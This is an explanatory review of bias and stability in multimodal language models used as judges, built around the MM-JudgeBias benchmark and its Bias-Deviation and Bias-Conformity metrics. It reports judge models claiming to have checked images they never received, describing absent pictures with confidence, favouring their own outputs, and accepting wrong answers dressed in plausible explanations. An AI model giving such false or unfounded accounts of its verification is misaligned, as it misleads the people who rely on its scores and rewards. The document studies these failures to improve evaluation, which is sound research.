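# Biases and stability of multimodal language models used as judges of outputs

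## What a multimodal judge does and what counts as bias

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input. Researchers and companies increasingly use such models to grade the outputs of other models, such as an answer to a question about a photograph or a picture generated from a prompt. A model in this role is called a multimodal judge, and it returns a score or a preference. Papers also use the terms MLLM-as-a-judge and VLM-as-a-judge, for multimodal large language model and vision-language model. The judge is biased if its verdicts lean in a consistent direction because of something that should not count, such as which of two answers comes first.

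A short script can mark multiple-choice answers without a judge, but open-ended outputs are harder to mark because many different wordings can be equally good. People can rate these outputs, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and raters often disagree with each other. Older automatic metrics count shared words instead. *CapArena* (2025), a benchmark of detailed image captions, explains that BLEU counts the short word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption, and CIDEr measures how well it fits the consensus of several references. Such metrics can score a good caption poorly because it uses different words from the reference, as with "a puppy napping on the sofa" and "a brown dog asleep on a couch". They can also score a wrong caption well, since "a red car"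 and "a blue car" differ by only one word. *GroundCap* (2025) compared seven automatic metrics, including BLEU and the related ROUGE-L, with human ratings of captions. No correlation exceeded 0.20 in absolute value, and the strongest was negative.

A language model looks good compared with those alternatives. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, judging text conversations, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Judges that also accept images followed within a year.

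### One judgment, worked through

In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) treat judgment as a function: the judge takes a query, an image and a response, and returns a whole number, in their case from 1 to 10.

An example in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) shows why a judge needs the query, the image and the responses. The query asks for the name of a park, and the image shows a bench but no legible name. One response says the name is not visible, while the other gives a name and says it is inscribed on the bench. To judge them properly, the model must work out from the query what would count as an answer, look for the inscription in the image, and mark down the response that invents one. Without the image, the invented name looks like the better answer because it is specific and on topic. A judge that saw the image but not the query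 would have trouble telling why the honest response mentions a name at all.

Human raters preferred the honest response, but the judge chose the one with the invented name. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question about the park directly, it correctly answered that the picture does not show the name. Lee and colleagues call it compositional bias when a judge relies on only some of the query, image and response, or on a mismatched combination of them.

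### Formats, directions and uses

The park example is a *pairwise comparison*, in which the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie. In *single-answer scoring*, the judge receives one response and gives it a number. In *reference-guided scoring*, it also receives a known good answer to compare against. Zheng and colleagues proposed these three formats for text. In *ranking*, a fourth format, the judge puts several outputs in order from best to worst.

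In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences and may drift when a newer model replaces the judge. References help only where a good one exists, and many open-ended tasks lack one.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) separates *image-to-text* tasks, such as answering questions about a picture or captioning it, from *text-to-image* tasks, where a model makes a picture from a prompt. In image-to-text tasks, the judge checks the text against the picture and has to catch errors such as a caption that mentions a statue when the park in the picture has none. In text-to-image tasks, the judge evaluates the picture itself, and the faults include shadows that point towards the light. Image editing doesn't quite fit either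 type, because the judge gets a source picture, an instruction and the edited result.

People use the verdicts mainly to score benchmarks and to supply rewards in training. On a benchmark, thousands of judgments add up to a ranking of models, and a biased judge puts a model in the wrong place. In training, the judge scores a model's outputs and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the next model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that developers also use judges to filter training data and select which outputs to keep.

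### The first benchmark of multimodal judges

The name and much of the method come from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They drew 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, which included captions, charts, mathematics, text inside images and web pages. Six models wrote about 17,000 responses. Six of the paper's authors, a small and not very neutral panel, rated responses independently. Eleven models then judged the same material by scoring, pairwise comparison and ranking.

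GPT-4V, the best judge of the time, did well only at pairwise comparison, where it matched the human choice in 77.3% of cases excluding ties and 63.6% including them. Its scores for single outputs had a correlation of only 0.490 with human scores. The correlation for Google's Gemini was 0.304, partly because Gemini gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5. GPT-4V's rankings had an average edit distance of 0.361 from the human rankings, where 0 means an identical order.

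The paper also reported three biases that researchers had already studied in judges of text: towards a judge's own responses, towards certain positions and towards longer answers. Lee and colleagues note that it did not address biases that arise only when a judge has to combine text with a picture. GPT-4V slightly favoured its own responses. LLaVA, an open model, had a severe position bias. When a ranking prompt contained the sequence ABCD, it returned ABCD as its ranking 88.2% of the time. To test for length bias, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 expand answers without seeing the picture, while keeping their intended meaning. Scores rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V as judge and by 0.75 with Gemini. This suggests a length bias but is not clean evidence of one, because fuller answers are sometimes better and part of the rise may be deserved.

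These models are long obsolete and their numbers say little about current judges. The design has lasted better. Several later studies reuse the dataset.

### Noise, inability and bias

A wrong verdict can have three quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

*Noise* is variation in a judge's ratings when nothing has changed. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested whether judges of edited images react to being told which model made the edit. With Gemini 3.5 as judge, the rating for following the instruction moved by an average of 1.78 points on a ten-point scale. A sham condition, in which the cue had zero strength, gave a noise floor of 1.75 points for the same rating, so nearly all of the apparent effect was noise. Averaging over more runs reduces this kind of noise.

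*Inability* means that the judge cannot detect the relevant detail. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses and changed only a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, so that the text contradicted the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of comparisons. In 14.0% of all comparisons, it also gave a wrong answer when asked about the detail directly, so it presumably could not detect it. A model with better vision might help in those cases, but averaging over runs will not.

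In another 16.4% of cases, the model answered the visual question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct response. Park and colleagues count both groups as "perceptual judgment bias", but only these cases are bias in the narrower sense, where the wording of the response outweighs evidence the judge has. The split is approximate because a correct direct answer can be a lucky guess.

A common test of whether a judge uses the image is to edit the picture so that a false statement becomes true, then check whether the verdict follows. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that a judge that ignores the image and one that cannot detect the edit will both score near zero. A low score therefore does not show that the judge ignores the image. Their clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 science questions. It scored 0.00 on the edited pictures, as a blind judge would, but on the original pictures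 it told correct reasoning from reasoning with a planted visual error every time.

*Systematic bias* has a direction, or at least a trigger, and persists when the query is repeated. The plainest example is the order of candidates. Huang and colleagues showed five judges two edits of the same picture, then swapped the order. In the worst case, 60.9% of the decisions reversed. When they repeated the query without swapping, between 1.0% and 10.5% reversed, so noise cannot explain the gap.

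A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of text. Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, but the share of wins it gave to one of the two answer positions was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

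### Why average agreement can hide a bias

Researchers usually validate a judge by counting how often it agrees with human raters. The agreement rate depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a biased judge can score well if the test contains many cases where its bias leads to the same verdict as the raters'.

Zou and colleagues sorted the pairs in the 2024 dataset by whether humans preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one that offers more explanation and detail. Humans preferred it in 68% of cases. GPT-4o agreed with humans 66.45% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 59 percentage points higher when humans preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. Together, these figures imply roughly 85% accuracy on the first kind of pair and 26% on the second, where random guessing would score 50%. With equal numbers of both kinds, overall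 accuracy among the judges they tested fell to around 55%.

Errors can also cancel out, so a bias may barely change accuracy. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 180 answers to visual questions, of which 96 were wrong. Without explanations, the average judge rejected about 41 of the wrong answers and accepted about 64 of the 84 right ones. When a plain, plausible explanation was added to each answer, it rejected about 29 wrong answers and accepted about 73 right ones. Total correct verdicts fell only from roughly 105 to 102, a drop in accuracy of less than two percentage points, but the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 points. The explanations had mostly made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Small open models accounted for much of this effect, and two of the newer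 proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations were included.

Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). On MT-Bench, a set of text conversations with human preferences, Norman and colleagues report a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. With two equally common labels, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.70. Kappa is still one number for the whole mix of cases, so it would not show the pattern that Zou and colleagues found.

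### What a sound judge should do

A better test changes one thing at a time and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. The expected result must be decided beforehand: the verdict should change if the edit affects quality and stay the same otherwise. Lee and colleagues measure the required drop in score with Bias-Deviation and the required stability with Bias-Conformity.

| What the test changes | The score should fall | The verdict should hold |
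|---|---|---|
| Query | Lee and colleagues delete it or substitute an unrelated one | They add an accurate caption of the picture |
| Image | They substitute a black rectangle or an unrelated picture | They alter its appearance slightly, keeping the content |
| Response | Khan and colleagues turn a red car into a blue one | They paraphrase it; Cai and colleagues attach an explanation to the same answer |
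| Order of candidates | Does not apply | Huang and colleagues swap two edits, and the same edit should win |
| Identity of the author | Does not apply | They name a model as the maker of the edit |

Both columns are necessary because a judge can be stable and still be wrong. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a short run in a simulated grid world had succeeded. GPT-5.4 was perfectly stable, giving the same verdicts whether the frames arrived as one storyboard or as separate images, but this was because it rejected nearly every run. It accepted only 6% of the successful ones.

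Less extreme versions of this are common, at least in text. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and had human annotators establish which edits made a claim go beyond its evidence. When they compared seven judges at a matched level of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

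The right-hand column of the table rests on the assumption that the change is harmless, which has to be checked. Brightening a picture is harmless if the instruction was to add a hat, but if the instruction was to make the scene darker, brightening damages the edit and a judge is correct to lower its score. Huang and colleagues therefore had separate models and human annotators check whether their visual cues left the requested edit intact. Many earlier studies simply assumed that their changes were harmless, so some of what they counted as bias may have been fair scoring.

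## Measuring sensitivity and stability

Stability and sensitivity should be measured together, because a useless judge can get full marks on a test of either one alone. A judge that gives every response an 8 is perfectly stable, and a judge whose score moves with every change, as much for a slightly brighter picture as for a missing one, is perfectly sensitive.

### Why one number is not enough

Averaging stability and sensitivity can give a passing score to a judge that ignores what it is judging, as Chen and colleagues show in their study of edited scientific claims. They define stability as the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity as the share of meaningful edits that change it. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 for stability and 0 for sensitivity, while one that always changes it scores 0 and 1. Both average 0.5, so both pass if the pass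 mark is 0.5 or lower. Weighting the two measures unevenly lowers one judge's score but raises the other's.

Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that no single score is enough. The lower of the sensitivity and stability scores is 0 for both extreme judges, so a rule based on it would reject them. However, it would not show whether a mediocre judge falls short on sensitivity or stability, which matters to anyone trying to fix the judge.

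A judge can also gain stability by losing sensitivity, or the reverse. Suppose a user accepts every output that a judge scores above a cut-off. With an extreme cut-off, nearly every verdict is the same, so stability is high and sensitivity is low. With a cut-off in the middle of the scores, stability is lower and sensitivity is higher. Two judges at their default settings may only be at different points of this trade-off, and the one that looks more sensitive can be the worse judge. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a graded score, applied the cut-off themselves, and compared sensitivity only where stability was at least 0.90.

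In the grid-world tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 was close to the constant judge. Qwen3-235B is a less obvious case. Zhang and colleagues paired each successful run with a failed one, made by changing one thing in the simulated world and replaying the same actions. Qwen3-235B accepted 67% of the successful runs, so its verdicts varied, but it never accepted a successful run while rejecting the failed run paired with it.

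### Bias-Deviation and Bias-Conformity

The benchmark of Lee and colleagues contains nine tests. Five damage the evidence by blanking the query, the picture or both, or by swapping in an unrelated query or picture. The other four make changes that the designers regard as harmless. These are the added caption and the altered appearance already described, an unrelated picture attached to a question that needs none, and the query or its keywords printed on the picture. None of the nine tests changes the wording of the response. Each test has its own set of 193 to 205 cases.

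The judge scores each case twice, once as it was and once after the change. Call the original score y, the score after the change y′, and the top of the scale S, which is 10 here. The five tests that damage the evidence use Bias-Deviation:

BD = average of max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1), over cases where y is above 1

The numerator is the drop in score, with a rise counted as zero. The denominator is the largest possible drop, given that the lowest score is 1. If a judge lowers its score from 9 to 5, the drop is four of a possible eight points, so BD is 0.5. Lee and colleagues exclude responses that already score 1, because the denominator would be zero.

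The four harmless tests use Bias-Conformity:

BC = average of 1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, S − y)

BC falls when a score changes in either direction. It is 1 minus the size of the change divided by the largest change possible from the original score. From 9, a judge can go down eight points or up one, so a move to 8 gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. From 5, it can go down four or up five, so a move to 6 gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A one-point change lowers BC more in the middle of the scale because the largest possible change is smaller there. A judge that gives mostly 9s will therefore get a better BC than one that gives mostly 5s, even if their scores change by the same amount.

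Lee and colleagues intend BD and BC together to distinguish a judge that is merely "volatile" from one that is "discerning". They also publish an average over all nine tests, five of BD and four of BC, and use it to rank judges when discussing overall reliability.

### What trivial judges would score

BD and BC both run from 0 to 1, but it is hard to tell whether 0.6 is a good score without knowing what a worthless judge would get. The figures below are calculated from the two definitions, not taken from Lee and colleagues.

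| Hypothetical judge | BD | BC | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Draws every score at random from 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Falls from 8 to 1 whenever anything changes | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Falls to 1 when evidence is damaged, otherwise holds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The constant judge gets nothing on five tests and full marks on four, and 4/9 is 0.44.

If the random judge's original score is y, its second score is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, so the average drop (counting rises as zero) is y(y − 1)/20. Dividing by y − 1 gives y/20. The average of y from 2 to 10 is 6, so BD is 0.30. For BC, the average change is between 44% and 50% of the largest possible change, depending on y. The mean is 47%, so BC is 0.53. The average over nine tests is (5 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.53)/9, or about 0.40.

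The bottom of the published average is therefore far above zero, and a score of 0.55 is much less impressive than it sounds. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested averaged between 0.539 and 0.869, and three of their 30 configurations fall below the 0.56 of the judge that collapses at any change. No real judge could behave quite like that, since it receives each version separately and has no information about whether anything has changed. The low averages also don't mean that those three are no better than a trivial judge, because a real judge can get the same average in a different way.

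### What is wrong with BD

BD counts drops and ignores rises, so random movement raises it. Suppose a judge gives a response a 6 with the picture and, without it, a 4 or an 8 with equal probability. Its average score is unchanged, but half of the time it drops two of five possible points, so its BD is 0.2. Random movement benefits strict judges more because their original scores are lower. A random move of one point up or down gives a BD of 0.25 at an original score of 3, but only 0.06 at 9. Subtracting the rises from the drops would remove most of this problem.

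The ideal built into BD's denominator is more debatable. BD reaches 1 only if every score falls to the minimum, and it isn't obvious that every score should. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the question is whether a large logistics building is more likely to have textured brick or smooth metal panels. The response picks metal and explains that warehouses usually use it because it is cheap and quick to build with. Without the picture, the claim about this building has no support, but the general reasoning is still sensible. A judge that lowered its score from 9 to 4 would be reasonable but would get a BD of 0.63.

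In another case, both the query and the picture are missing, and the response says that an angle inscribed in a semicircle is always a right angle. This is true whatever the question was. Perhaps the response still deserves a 1 because there is no question for it to answer, but a careful human marker might well refuse to score it.

Lee and colleagues tested this by letting three judges answer "N/A". They excluded the refusals from the calculation, and the overall averages fell only slightly, which they take as support for their method. But a refusal is arguably the best response to a missing question, so excluding refusals removes cases the judge handled well. With both the query and the picture removed, GPT-5 mini refused 87% of the time. Its BD was 0.34 when it had to give a number and 0.15 on the cases it didn't refuse. Counting each refusal as a full drop would give about 0.89. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking,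 the same calculation raises BD from 0.41 to 0.96. LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained specifically to judge, rarely refused and would stay near 0.4. For at least some judges, then, a low BD in this test partly reflects the requirement to give a number.

How a judge uses the scale also affects its BD. A judge that never scores below 7 cannot get a BD above 0.33, even if it notices every missing picture and lowers its score to 7 each time. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a description of each score level to the prompt. The overall averages of the same three judges changed by less than 0.02, so different readings of the scale probably do not explain the main pattern. However, the descriptions could not settle what score a response deserves when its evidence is missing.

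### What is wrong with BC

BC does not measure the direction of a score change, which often matters. The caption test checks whether redundant information inflates a score, but a judge that goes from 6 to 7 gets the same BC as one that goes from 6 to 5, even though only the first inflated the score. BC also stays high when scores near the top of the scale are inflated, because they have little room to rise. An original 9 can rise by at most one point, which still gives a BC of 0.875.

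A bigger problem is that some of the changes meant to be harmless are not. The test of visual appearance can turn the picture upside down or mirror it, in combination with seven to nine changes to such things as colour and sharpness. Lee and colleagues' example for this test asks for coordinates measured from the bottom-left dot of a diagram. Mirroring that diagram changes the right answer, so a judge that changes its score may be correct. In their published example of the caption test, the picture is a table of singers, but the added caption describes a man in a café. This may be a slip in the figure and not in the data, but a mismatched caption does not test redundant information. The check on the unrelated pictures was better, because people looked at all 197 pairs and confirmed that none of the pictures was relevant to its question.

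Noise lowers BC too. Across the tested judges, the variance of scores between repeated runs averaged 0.8. A judge that gives the same unaltered case a 7 in 40% of runs, an 8 in 20% and a 9 in 40% has this variance, and comparing one of its runs with another gives a BC of 0.86. The average BC over all judges and all four tests was 0.87. Noise of this kind could therefore account for the whole average shortfall from 1, if Lee and colleagues computed BC separately for each run and averaged afterwards. Rare but large jumps with the same variance would account for less of it. Noise cannot explain the shortfall for every judge, because LLaVA-Critic-7B had a variance of 0.0 between runs and its BC was still between 0.82 and 0.93.

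### Averaging the two

A random judge gets 0.53 on BC and 0.30 on BD, so a given difference in score does not mean the same thing on both scales. Most of the difference between judges comes from BD. Judges' averages range from 0.30 to 0.83 across the five BD tests, but only from 0.76 to 0.94 across the four BC tests. The combined ranking therefore mostly reflects sensitivity, and a serious loss of stability barely affects it.

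One could rescale BC so that the random judge scores 0, as Cohen's kappa does to correct agreement for chance. A BC of 0.87 would then become 0.72. The same correction makes less sense for BD, because a random judge scores better on it than a perfectly steady judge that ignores the damage, so a BD of 0.2 is "worse than random" only in a formal sense.

The nine tests also use different cases, so no single case shows both whether a judge's score drops when the picture is removed and whether it stays steady when the picture is brightened. With about 200 cases per test, the standard error of one BD value can be as large as 0.035, so small gaps between judges on a single test may be due to chance.

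### Does the authors' safeguard work?

Lee and colleagues knew that a judge that gives every case the same score gets a perfect BC. They ran everything three times and reported the variance between runs and between cases alongside the scores. Such a judge would have no variance between cases, whereas the real judges averaged 6.1, with a minimum of 2.3. They infer that the models were not simply repeating one score.

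That inference is sound, and the two variances together also rule out pure guessing. A judge that scored at random would have a variance of 8.25 both between cases and between runs, but no tested judge exceeded 2.4 between runs.

The two variances cannot rule out a judge that reads only the response. Such a judge would give fluent answers high scores and clumsy ones low scores, so its variance between cases could take any value. But its score would never move, because the response is identical before and after every change. It would get a BD of 0, a BC of 1 and an average of 0.44, the same as the judge that always answers 8, and its two variances would look acceptable. The benchmark is meant to catch this failure, and the separate BD column does catch it, but the safeguard adds little here. It is therefore better to read BD and BC side by side and ignore the average.

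### Adding a run in which nothing changes

The variance between runs measures how noisy a judge is, but it is not on the same scale as BC, so a reader cannot subtract one from the other. An older framework for text judges, presented in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), handled this better, and Lee and colleagues name it as a motivation for theirs. Each judge decided a case, then decided it again once with a potentially biasing change and once with no change. The *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change, and the *consistency rate* is the share that stay the same when the unchanged case is repeated.

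The second number can completely change the conclusion. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict with real model names as with anonymous labels in 85.8% of cases. It kept its verdict in only 85.6% of cases when nothing had changed, so the first figure is not evidence of a bias towards famous names. When it was told that most people preferred one of the answers, it kept only 63.8% of its verdicts, well below the repeat rate. The models are obsolete, but the same comparison would have been easy to add to BC.

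A judge that gives the same answers on every repeat run can still react to trivial changes in its input, so a repeat run is not a complete control. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen multimodal models 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kick the bucket" and asked whether each phrase was literal or figurative. The task was labelling rather than scoring outputs, but the difficulty is the same. The models always chose their most probable answer, which removes most of the noise between runs, and they were told to ignore any picture. Adding a picture that matched the sentence still changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. As a control, the researchers kept the picture but deleted the paragraph telling the model to ignore it, which changed 11.6%. Some of the changes may therefore come from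 a general sensitivity to any edit of the input, and the picture seems to add to it.

The average agreement with human labels again hid all of this, staying between 53.7% and 54.7% with or without a picture. The changes did not follow the pictures: where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went towards the meaning shown. A measure like BC would detect this instability but could not show whether the changes went in the expected direction.

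*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing text judges, combines three measures: how often a verdict changes on a plain repeat, how often it changes after a harmless edit, and how often the judge detects a deliberate deterioration. On conversations scored from 1 to 10, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was the steadiest of three judges. Harmless edits changed only 2.4% to 2.8% of its verdicts, but it detected only about half of the deteriorations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 65% to 69%, but harmless edits changed about 12% of its verdicts, compared with 4% to 5% on a plain repeat.

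This apparent trade-off did not hold everywhere. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was both the most stable and the most sensitive of the three judges, and Gemma was the worst at both. A judge's stability and sensitivity on one kind of task are a poor guide to how it will perform on another.

In an audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Hassell and colleagues counted a one-point change after a harmless edit as stable, but counted any drop after a deterioration as detection. A fall from 8 to 7 would therefore pass both tests. The detection rate also depended on which model wrote the deteriorated versions. Switching between two such models changed it by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 points for the rate of change after harmless edits. Measured sensitivity depends on the kind and severity of the damage tested, so a BD measured with a black picture is weak evidence of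 how a judge would react to one wrong colour.

None of these measures requires the original score to be right. BD and BC compare a judge's scores only with each other, so a judge could give a false answer a 9, keep that score when the picture is brightened, lower it to 1 when the picture is removed, and get perfect results on both measures. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because they can tell from their simulator which runs succeeded, and they report correctness alongside stability and sensitivity. Measuring correctness for open-ended answers about photographs requires someone to supply the correct judgments first.

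## Judging when the question or image is missing or wrong

One puzzle in the benchmark of Lee and colleagues shows a spiral path through numbered squares. The query asks for the sum of the numbers along the path, with the total resetting to zero after each 5. The response gives 6, on the grounds that only 1, 2 and 3 come after the last 5. As judge, GPT-5.1 scored this response 10 out of 10. It then judged the same query and response with a black rectangle in place of the puzzle, and again gave 10 out of 10. In its feedback it wrote that the last 5 in the image "is indeed followed only by the sequence 1, 2, 3".

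Lee and colleagues interpret this as the judge checking the arithmetic but not the source of the numbers. Their reading is charitable, because GPT-5.1's output described checking the numbers against an image it did not have.

They give this case as an example of compositional bias, which means systematic failure to combine the query, the image and the response.

### Answering without a picture, and judging without one

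Models also answer visual questions when the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt included extra instructions common in benchmarks. Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six widely used benchmarks.

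That last figure shows why relying on text is a different problem for a judge than for a model that answers questions. An answering model can score well this way because the wording of many questions gives the answer away. A judge has to decide whether the evidence supports a particular response, and a claim about a picture has no support without the picture, however likely the claim may be. The judge also sees the response, which the answering model does not, and which describes the picture in confident detail. GPT-5.1 can only have got its account of the spiral from that response.

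Compositional bias includes more than judges relying on text at the expense of the image. For example, a judge may ignore the query, or it may raise its score because a caption repeats what the image already shows.

Following the text does not prove that a model prefers text, either. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) treat a model as combining evidence from text and image with its prior beliefs. They separate the strength of each piece of evidence from any bias towards one source, and find that a model can follow the text even while it gives visual evidence more weight. A black rectangle provides no evidence about the spiral, so a judge that falls back on the text has not shown that it prefers text, but it is wrong to remain as confident as before.

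### How Lee and colleagues built the benchmark

MM-JudgeBias contains 1,804 cases, with pictures from 29 existing benchmarks. The pictures include photographs, scanned documents, charts, tables, app screens, medical images and exam questions. Of the cases, 634 require finding information in a document, chart or screen, 537 test reasoning, 346 test knowledge and 287 test perception.

Lee and colleagues replaced the original questions, which they thought were too easy to expose bias in strong models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each picture and ranked them, favouring those that need both the picture and the text. Twelve human annotators then picked the best of the three, but rejected it if it contradicted the picture, could be answered without the picture, strayed from the intended subject or had no answer. About half of the final cases are "hard", meaning they need at least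 two successive steps of reasoning.

The rule that a question must need its picture is hard to enforce by inspection. The warehouse question described earlier passed, although common sense already favours metal panels over brick. Asadi and colleagues argue that models also pick up patterns in wording and benchmark structure that people don't notice. They trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some judges in MM-JudgeBias may therefore have kept a high score because the response was probably right, which would be a milder fault than it appears.

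GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which vary in quality, each wrote about a third of the responses. All three also serve as judges, and a side test showed some self-preference. Much of that effect should cancel out, because both versions of a case contain the same response.

The judges were 26 models. Four ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 30 configurations, and each configuration judged everything three times. According to the prompt, the judge would receive an instruction, a response and an image, and had to write feedback on the response "strictly based on how well it follows the given instruction", then give a score. The judge was not told to check the response against the image, and some of the results below may depend on that.

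### The nine changes

Three of the nine tests outlined earlier remove the question, the image or both. Lee and colleagues hold that a sound judge should lower its score in all three, because it can no longer determine whether the response answers the question correctly.

Two tests replace the query or the image with one from an unrelated case. A sound judge should detect the mismatch and lower the response's score.

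The four harmless changes should not change the score. Lee and colleagues append captions written by GPT-5.1 to the query. The questions that need no picture include a request for a three-sentence fantasy story. When the researchers add the query or a keyword to the picture, they put it in a translucent box and add space at the bottom so that the text does not cover anything.

| Change | Measure | Mean of 30 configurations | Lowest and highest |
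|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | BD | 0.287 | 0.05–0.91 |
| No query | BD | 0.317 | 0.12–0.59 |
| No query and black image | BD | 0.547 | 0.14–0.99 |
| Wrong query | BD | 0.976 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Wrong image | BD | 0.516 | 0.16–0.97 |
| Caption added to the query | BC | 0.856 | 0.74–0.94 |
| Unneeded image | BC | 0.905 | 0.78–0.97 |
| Altered appearance | BC | 0.835 | 0.74–0.93 |
| Text written on the image | BC | 0.874 | 0.77–0.94 |

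As calculated earlier, random scoring would give a BD of 0.30 and a BC of 0.53, while a judge that always gave the same score would get a BD of 0 and a BC of 1.

### What the judges missed

A BD of 0.287 corresponds to a score of 9 falling to about 6.7, so on average a response about a picture the judge could not see still got a decent score. This mean BD is slightly below the figure for random scoring, as are the values for 21 of the 30 configurations. These judges were not scoring at random, because their scores varied far too little between runs. But a BD this low would not alone distinguish a judge that noticed the missing picture from one that was guessing.

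When the query was wrong, the same judges' scores fell from 9 to about 1.2, almost the bottom of the scale. This test is easy because the mismatch is between two pieces of text, so a judge can detect it without the image. In one published case, the response is about blue crabs and horseshoe crabs, and the substituted question is about re-sorting a table by location and year.

The wrong-query result also shows that a general tendency to avoid low scores does not explain the other results. Every configuration had a BD of at least 0.87 on this test, so all of them can give a score of 1 or close to it. Most apparently did not treat a missing image as a reason to score that low.

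The no-query result is harder to interpret. No configuration scored above 0.59, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had nearly perfect scores on most of the other damage tests, scored only 0.278. One reason may be that responses often restate the question. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the deleted query asks for the size on the tag of a shirt with white text on a black background, and the response repeats that description and says the tag indicates a medium. A judge can infer the question from this response and check the answer against the image. Such a response may not deserve a 1, so this test is weaker evidence of bias than the black-image test.

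Gemini 3 Pro's other scores fit this explanation. Its BD was 0.988 with neither query nor image, so it did not simply overlook the empty query. It seems to have given credit when it could check the response against the image, and none when it had nothing to check against. GPT-5.1, by contrast, had a BD of 0.192 with a black image, 0.211 with no query and 0.200 with neither, so removing both lowered a response's score about as much as removing either one.

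The judges came much closer to the ideal on the harmless changes. The altered-appearance test has the lowest mean, but it can mirror or invert a picture, which sometimes changes the right answer. The unneeded image changed scores the least.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the content of the unneeded image matters, and they concluded that it has an effect of its own. GPT-5 mini had a BC of 0.948 with either an unrelated picture or a blank one attached. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had 0.940 with the unrelated picture and 0.957 with the blank one, and LLaVA-Critic-7B had 0.953 and 0.971. The content may matter for the last two judges, but even for them the blank picture alone produced well over half of the drop in BC. For GPT-5 mini, it produced practically all of the drop.

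Omar and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models in their idiom study. GPT-5.2 changed 10.0% of its labels when given a picture that matched the sentence and 9.1% when the picture showed the opposite meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 10.9% and 11.8%, respectively. In both experiments, most of the change seems to come from including a picture at all.

### A wrong picture is not always easier to spot than a black one

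In 29 of the 30 configurations, scores fell further with a wrong image than with a black one. In the other, the two drops were nearly the same. Lee and colleagues infer that judges are better at detecting contradictions than at recognising that something is missing.

A judge that identifies a contradiction may still not lower the score, however. In another published case, the response adds two funding amounts from a financial report, but the original image has been replaced with a picture of elephants. The feedback from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct stated that the picture showed elephants in water and contained no financial data. It then said that this "does not impact the task's completion", citing the instruction to judge how well the response followed the query. It also said that the response had correctly identified the two amounts, although the model had no way to check them.

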